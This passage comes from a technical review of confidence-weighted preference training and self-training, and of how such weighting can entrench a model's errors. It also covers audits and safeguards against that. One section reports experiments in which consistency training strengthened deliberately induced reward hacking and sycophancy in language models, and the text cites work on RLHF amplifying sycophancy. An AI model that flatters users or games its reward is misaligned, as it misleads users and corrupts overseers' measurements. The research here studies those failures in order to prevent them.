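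The theoretical guarantees avoid this ambiguity by assuming that one factor is known. rDPO's guarantee assumes a known error rate. RE-PO recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences, and Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method fail. Flipping-aware DPO has one guarantee that the trained model will be right if the estimated error rates are, and another that the estimated error rates will be right if the model is.

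Comparison with a second model offers only limited help in checking which labels are wrong. With 20% of labels reversed, PLC-DPO's estimates identified the reversed pairs with an AUROC of 0.73. On the unaltered pairs, the same estimates were better at predicting which labels disagreed with an independent reward model, with an AUROC of 0.78. Cho and colleagues present this as external support, and some of those labels may be mistakes. But two models can also favor the same kinds of responses when the annotator did not, and the paper lists shared systematic errors among the method's limitations.

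A second human vote is more informative, provided the two annotators don't make the same mistakes. On pair 3, with reliabilities of 0.9, a single label has a 0.5 chance of being correct. A second matching vote raises that chance to 0.9, and all five votes raise it above 0.999. RE-PO's formula leaves out this effect because it calculates each label's chance of being correct separately, even when several people have labelled the same pair. A developer could use the conflict between the model and the label to choose which pairs to send back to annotators, and let them decide the label.

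## How confidence-based training can reinforce a model's errors and priorities

A model that labels its own training pairs can become more confident in its mistakes. Human labels help to counteract this, but if the model's predictions help to set the weights, they still affect which pairs get the most training. These weights measure how difficult each pair is for the model, which can differ from how much the pair matters. For example, under a rule that favours uncertainty, a model that is confidently wrong about drug doses and unsure about birthday messages would be trained more on birthday messages.

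### Two groups of prompts over two rounds

Suppose a model is confidently wrong on one group of prompts, where it gives the better answer a probability p of 0.10 (as in pair 3), and unsure on another, where p is 0.55 (as in pair 2). One rule weights each pair by the model's confidence, |2p − 1|, and the other by its uncertainty, 1 − |2p − 1|. In each round, the margin moves by twice the weighted DPO push. The labels are either correct human labels or the model's own choices, which are wrong in the first group and right in the second.

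| Labels | Weights | Confidently wrong group: p after rounds 1 and 2 | Unsure group: p after rounds 1 and 2 | Confidently wrong group's share of the first push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Equal | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.75, 0.83 | 18% |
| Model's own | Favour confidence | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.57, 0.60 | 64% |
| Model's own | Favour uncertainty | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.73, 0.79 | 5% |
| Human | Equal | 0.40, 0.69 | 0.75, 0.83 | 67% |
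| Human | Favour confidence | 0.32, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.60 | 94% |
| Human | Favour uncertainty | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.79 | 31% |

When the model supplies the labels, its errors grow under every rule. They grow slowly because DPO pushes weakly on labels the model already agrees with, but under the confidence rule 64% of the push strengthens those errors. They would grow faster if the developer replaced the reference with the current model before each round. DPO's p would then return to 0.5, and if the weights and labels still came from the old scores, the first push towards the wrong answers would be 0.40 instead of 0.08.

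With human labels, the confidence rule corrects the errors at first, but its weight falls to zero as p approaches 0.5, so the correction stalls there. The uncertainty rule moves p in the right direction on both groups, but p reaches only 0.20 on the confidently wrong group, compared with 0.69 under equal weights. Part of that gap exists because the weights are below 1. Rescaling them would speed up learning on both groups but leave the confidently wrong group with 31% of the training signal.

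### How far human labels limit the drift

On contested pairs, weighting can distort what a model learns even from a fixed set of human labels. Suppose 60% of the labels on many similar pairs favour the longer answer, and each round trains the model until p, its probability for the longer answer, matches the weighted share of labels favouring that answer. An entropy weight is the same for all these labels, so p stays at 0.60. But if each label is weighted by the probability the model assigns to it, labels for the longer answer get a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.4. The weighted share is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. The next round uses weights of 0.69 and 0.31, which raises the share to 0.77, and further rounds move it towards 1.

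A weaker dependence on p does much less harm. With FocalPO's weight, p^0.05, the same process stops at about 60.5%, and with an exponent of 0.5 it stops at 69%. (These figures treat the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.)

The labels may also be biased from the start. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour answers that affirm their own views, the learned reward will favour agreement, and strong optimisation can amplify that preference.

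### Rewards for confident mistakes

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of using a model's confidence to determine its reward in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems without answer keys. The model answers each problem several times, and each attempt's reward depends on how well it agrees with the others. One version gives a reward of 1 to the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Another bases each answer's reward on its share of the attempts.

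Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and two give another wrong answer. The majority rule rewards the 12 wrong attempts and denies a reward to the two right ones, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, an average error of 0.875. Rewarding each attempt by the share of attempts that gave the same answer lowers the average error to 0.69. If the most common answer had been right, the majority rule would have made no errors. Confidence therefore makes the reward more accurate only when the model is right, and makes it less accurate otherwise.

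To separate the causes of failure, the researchers corrupted the true rewards in a controlled way while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. More reward errors slowed learning and eventually made it collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own predictions helped on problems where its most common answer was right and hurt on problems where that answer was wrong.

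They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems and tested it on six benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| A model's judgment | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of attempts | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority answer | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
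| Ensemble of two models | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Most of the methods that didn't use true answers raised average accuracy, but all of them lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once. The model solved some problems more reliably but stopped solving others that it had occasionally gotten right.

Tan and colleagues propose an ensemble as the remedy. Two models pool their answers, and the reward combines a majority vote with each answer's share of the pool, giving the majority vote more weight when the models are jointly confident. A selection step then sets how many attempts to train on. Removing the ensemble hurt performance more than removing any other component.

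The selection step was much worse at detecting wrong majorities. It kept an average of 12.0 of 16 attempts when the majority was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. When the majority was wrong, the step reduced the average reward error only from 65.5% to 50.5%.

These results apply most directly to CW-PO, whose helper replaces the human labels with its own. When a method keeps the human label and uses a positive weight, the model's confidence can change the size of a pair's effect on training but not its direction.

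### Confidence after repeated self-training

A model may become more certain without becoming less accurate overall. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident. A rule that favors the most confident labels relies on this group.

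Self-training doesn't have to sharpen a model's probabilities. If the model trains on random samples from its own distribution, the expected gradient is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The loop departed from this ideal by training on each answer twice and by cutting off unlikely words during sampling. With both departures removed, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat, though the researchers tested this combination with only one random seed.

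Confidence weights also break the balance. If every answer y has a fixed weight w(y), the expected gradient becomes ∇ Σ w(y)p(y), so training raises the probability of highly weighted answers. If the model already favours those answers, it becomes more confident even without repeated training or restricted sampling.

Sumit and colleagues tested several changes to the loop. They first calibrated the starting model, then measured how far its average confidence moved above or below its accuracy. The AUROC for using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones started at 0.711.

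| Training in each round | Seeds | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 3 | +0.049 | 0.704 |
| Random half | 3 | −0.003 | 0.721 |
| Most confident half | 1 | +0.046 | 0.725 |
| Ignoring words with probability above 0.9 | 3 | −0.019 | 0.714 |
| Focal loss | 3 | −0.132 | 0.742 |
| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | 3 | −0.190 | 0.720 |

Training on the most confident half of the examples made the model overconfident, while training on a random half did not. This comparison is the closest to confidence weighting, but the confident half was run with only one seed, so the result only suggests a risk. AUROC was no worse than with the random half, so this run gives no sign that selecting by confidence made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

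The focal loss improved AUROC but made the model underconfident. Adjusting the temperature to restore the starting model's average entropy corrected most of this underconfidence and required no labels. The focal loss also gives less total weight to the data, and three seeds were too few to show that it did better than training less.

In these experiments, the focal factor applies to each word of a generated answer, whereas FocalPO applies its factor to a whole preference pair and in the opposite direction. The loop also had no human judgments to correct it. Reference answers, the closest substitute, prevented overconfidence but made the model very underconfident.

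### Which habits grow stronger

The average effect of self-training can hide opposite effects on different behaviours. In Africa and Mani (2026), *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the researchers first trained models to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied seven methods that encourage a model to agree with itself, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 602 runs in total. For the methods that generate new training labels, the paper reports how often the unwanted behaviour declined:

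| Behaviour | Runs in which it declined |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong arithmetic) | 25% |

The explanation may be that reward hacking takes many forms that rarely agree, while sycophantic answers follow one template of praise and confirmation. Labels from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. If so, agreement would strengthen whichever behaviour is more uniform, whether good or bad.

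One of the methods, which resembles weighting by confidence, samples three answers and trains on the one with the highest average log-probability. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 percentage points on average and fell in only 15% of runs. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer made by always choosing the most probable next word, and sycophancy fell by 0.7 points. They conclude that selecting among answers causes the increase. But the control also favours high-probability text, so the comparison doesn't isolate confidence as the cause.

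Selection explains less of the decline in reward hacking, because reward hacking also declined when the model trained on one answer without selection. The researchers prove that choosing the highest-scoring answer increases a bad behaviour if that behaviour becomes more common as the score rises. In most cases they measured, the behaviour's frequency barely changed with the score. A developer can run the same check on a weighting rule by sorting labelled pairs by weight and counting how often the preferred answer shows a known fault.

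Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama but barely changed in the versions that had already been through preference training. This suggests that earlier human feedback can protect a model, although the two versions differ in other ways too. The misbehaviour was artificial, and the new labels came from models. For human labels to entrench sycophancy in the same way, either the raters would have to reward flattery or the weights would have to favour the pairs where raters rewarded it.

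### Minority patterns and loss of coverage

Weighting can also reduce what a model learns from less common preferences. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models on forum answers ranked by users' votes. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then rose slowly on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the rest. A rule that discounts labels that contradict the early model's predictions would most heavily discount the pairs from which the model later learns to judge answers by more than length.

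A separate scorer can also favor some preferences over others. *WorldPM* used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to remove every forum pair whose label it contradicted. Models trained on the kept pairs scored about 85% on RewardBench, while models trained on the removed pairs scored 16% to 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. *WorldPM* interprets this as a sign that the removed labels express real preferences rather than noise.

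But random mistakes would produce the same result. If an accurate reward model selects only the labels it disagrees with, the selected mistakes will all favor the worse response. The effect of filtering also depended on the data source. Filtering raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 on Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 on data from StackExchange, which has stricter moderation.

For some purposes, the labels a model disagrees with are the useful ones. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for cultural minorities and keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the minority's label, which leaves about a third to a half of the data. A filter that kept only the labels the general model agrees with would discard these pairs.

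Repeated rounds of training can make the imbalance worse, since a model's bias towards the most commonly preferred features can grow as it generates new training answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a method that records how often people prefer each feature in the original data and keeps those proportions when assigning features to new prompts. This reduced the bias in the paper's experiments.

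Weights can narrow a model's range of answers even when they aren't based on its confidence. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on answers people had written on Reddit and StackExchange. They weighted the answers to each question by readers' ratings, then measured the probability the models assigned to other human-written answers. This probability was lower than with equal weights in every setting, whether the weights favoured popular or unpopular answers.

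The researchers then shuffled the weights among the answers to each question, ten times for each of four combinations of model and dataset. All 40 random assignments reduced coverage of the held-out answers at least as much as the real preference weights did.

If two answers are equally common among people, weighting them 0.88 and 0.12 moves the training target away from that even split. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the even split is 0.43, whichever answer gets the larger weight.

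The result applies only partly to pair weighting, because these weights apply to competing answers to one question, while a pair weight changes how much a whole comparison counts. If each prompt has one pair, pair weights change how much each prompt counts and don't directly favour one of its answers over the other. Yuan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO without extra weights, which also reduced the probability of held-out human answers in all four settings, so coverage loss comes partly from preference training itself. This loss isn't always a fault, since people may not want an assistant to write like a typical forum user.

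### Safeguards

Abas and colleagues warn that if the weights come from the model's current outputs, pairs it already favours can gain weight and make it more overconfident. To guard against this feedback loop, they recommend taking the weights from a different model, which is the simplest option, or from a frozen or delayed copy of the model being trained.

A separate model can still pass on its own errors. When Africa and Mani chose answers with an external reward model, sycophancy still increased. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that all five reward models tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. Adding such an expression to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

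An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. The two-model ensemble of Tan and colleagues is the strongest evidence for this approach, but it was used to set rewards for mathematics, where wrong answers can differ in many ways. In *WorldPM*, filtering forum preferences with two reward models together gave a RewardBench score of 85.7, no better than filtering with either alone (86.0 and 86.9).

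Other safeguards limit how far the weights can vary. The table compares them using the two examples from the start of this section. The middle column uses human labels and the rule favouring uncertainty. The last column starts from a 60–40 split in the labels and weights each example by its label probability over repeated rounds.

| Safeguard | Confidently wrong group's share of the first push | Final p for the 60–40 group |
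|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1.00 |
| Weights frozen after the first model | 31% | 0.69 |
| No weight below 0.05 | 31% | 0.97 |
| No weight below 0.5 | 53% | 0.67 |
| Random fifth of pairs at full weight | 44% | 0.75 |
| Equal weights | 67% | 0.60 |

Freezing the weights prevents the distortion from growing after the first round but doesn't remove it. It also preserves the first model's priorities, so a pair that wrongly received a low weight keeps it. A high floor on the weights reduces both problems but weakens the effect of the weighting. TUR-DPO's floor of 0.05 is too low to help much. Abas and colleagues prove that, with a share ε of wrong labels, the bias from the weights is at most (1 − w_min)ε, up to a constant, where w_min is the floor. With 20% wrong labels, a floor of 0.05 lowers this limit only from 0.20 to 0.19, while a floor of 0.5 lowers it to 0.10. A cap on the weights keeps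 a few pairs from dominating, provided the developer applies it after any rescaling.

An audit can find a shift in priorities that isn't visible in the average weight. If a topic has 10% of the pairs and an average weight of 0.3, while the rest average 0.8, the topic gets only 4% of the total weight. The developer should compare the totals of both w and w(1 − p) across topics and annotator groups, since DPO's own factor, 1 − p, also affects how much each pair counts. Abas and colleagues suggest tracking the rank correlation between the weights and the model's current confidence, and treating a rise as a sign of a feedback loop. If an audit shows that short answers or one group's votes are losing influence, people still have to decide whether they should.

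Keeping a random sample of pairs at equal weight in the training data guarantees every kind of pair some influence, as a floor on the weights does. A developer can also train a second model on random pairs with equal weights, using as many pairs and steps as a weighted run, and compare the two models by topic to see what the weights changed. The random half in the self-training study and the shuffled weights of Yuan and colleagues were controls of this kind, and both revealed effects that a comparison with the untrained model would have missed.

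Most of these safeguards remain untested for weights on human-labelled preference pairs. Nobody seems to have compared frozen weights with continually updated ones over several rounds, or measured whether weight floors, audits by topic and annotator group, or an equally weighted random sample prevent entrenchment. A test would need pairs with several human votes each, including some that the starting model gets confidently wrong, and would need to report results for those separately.
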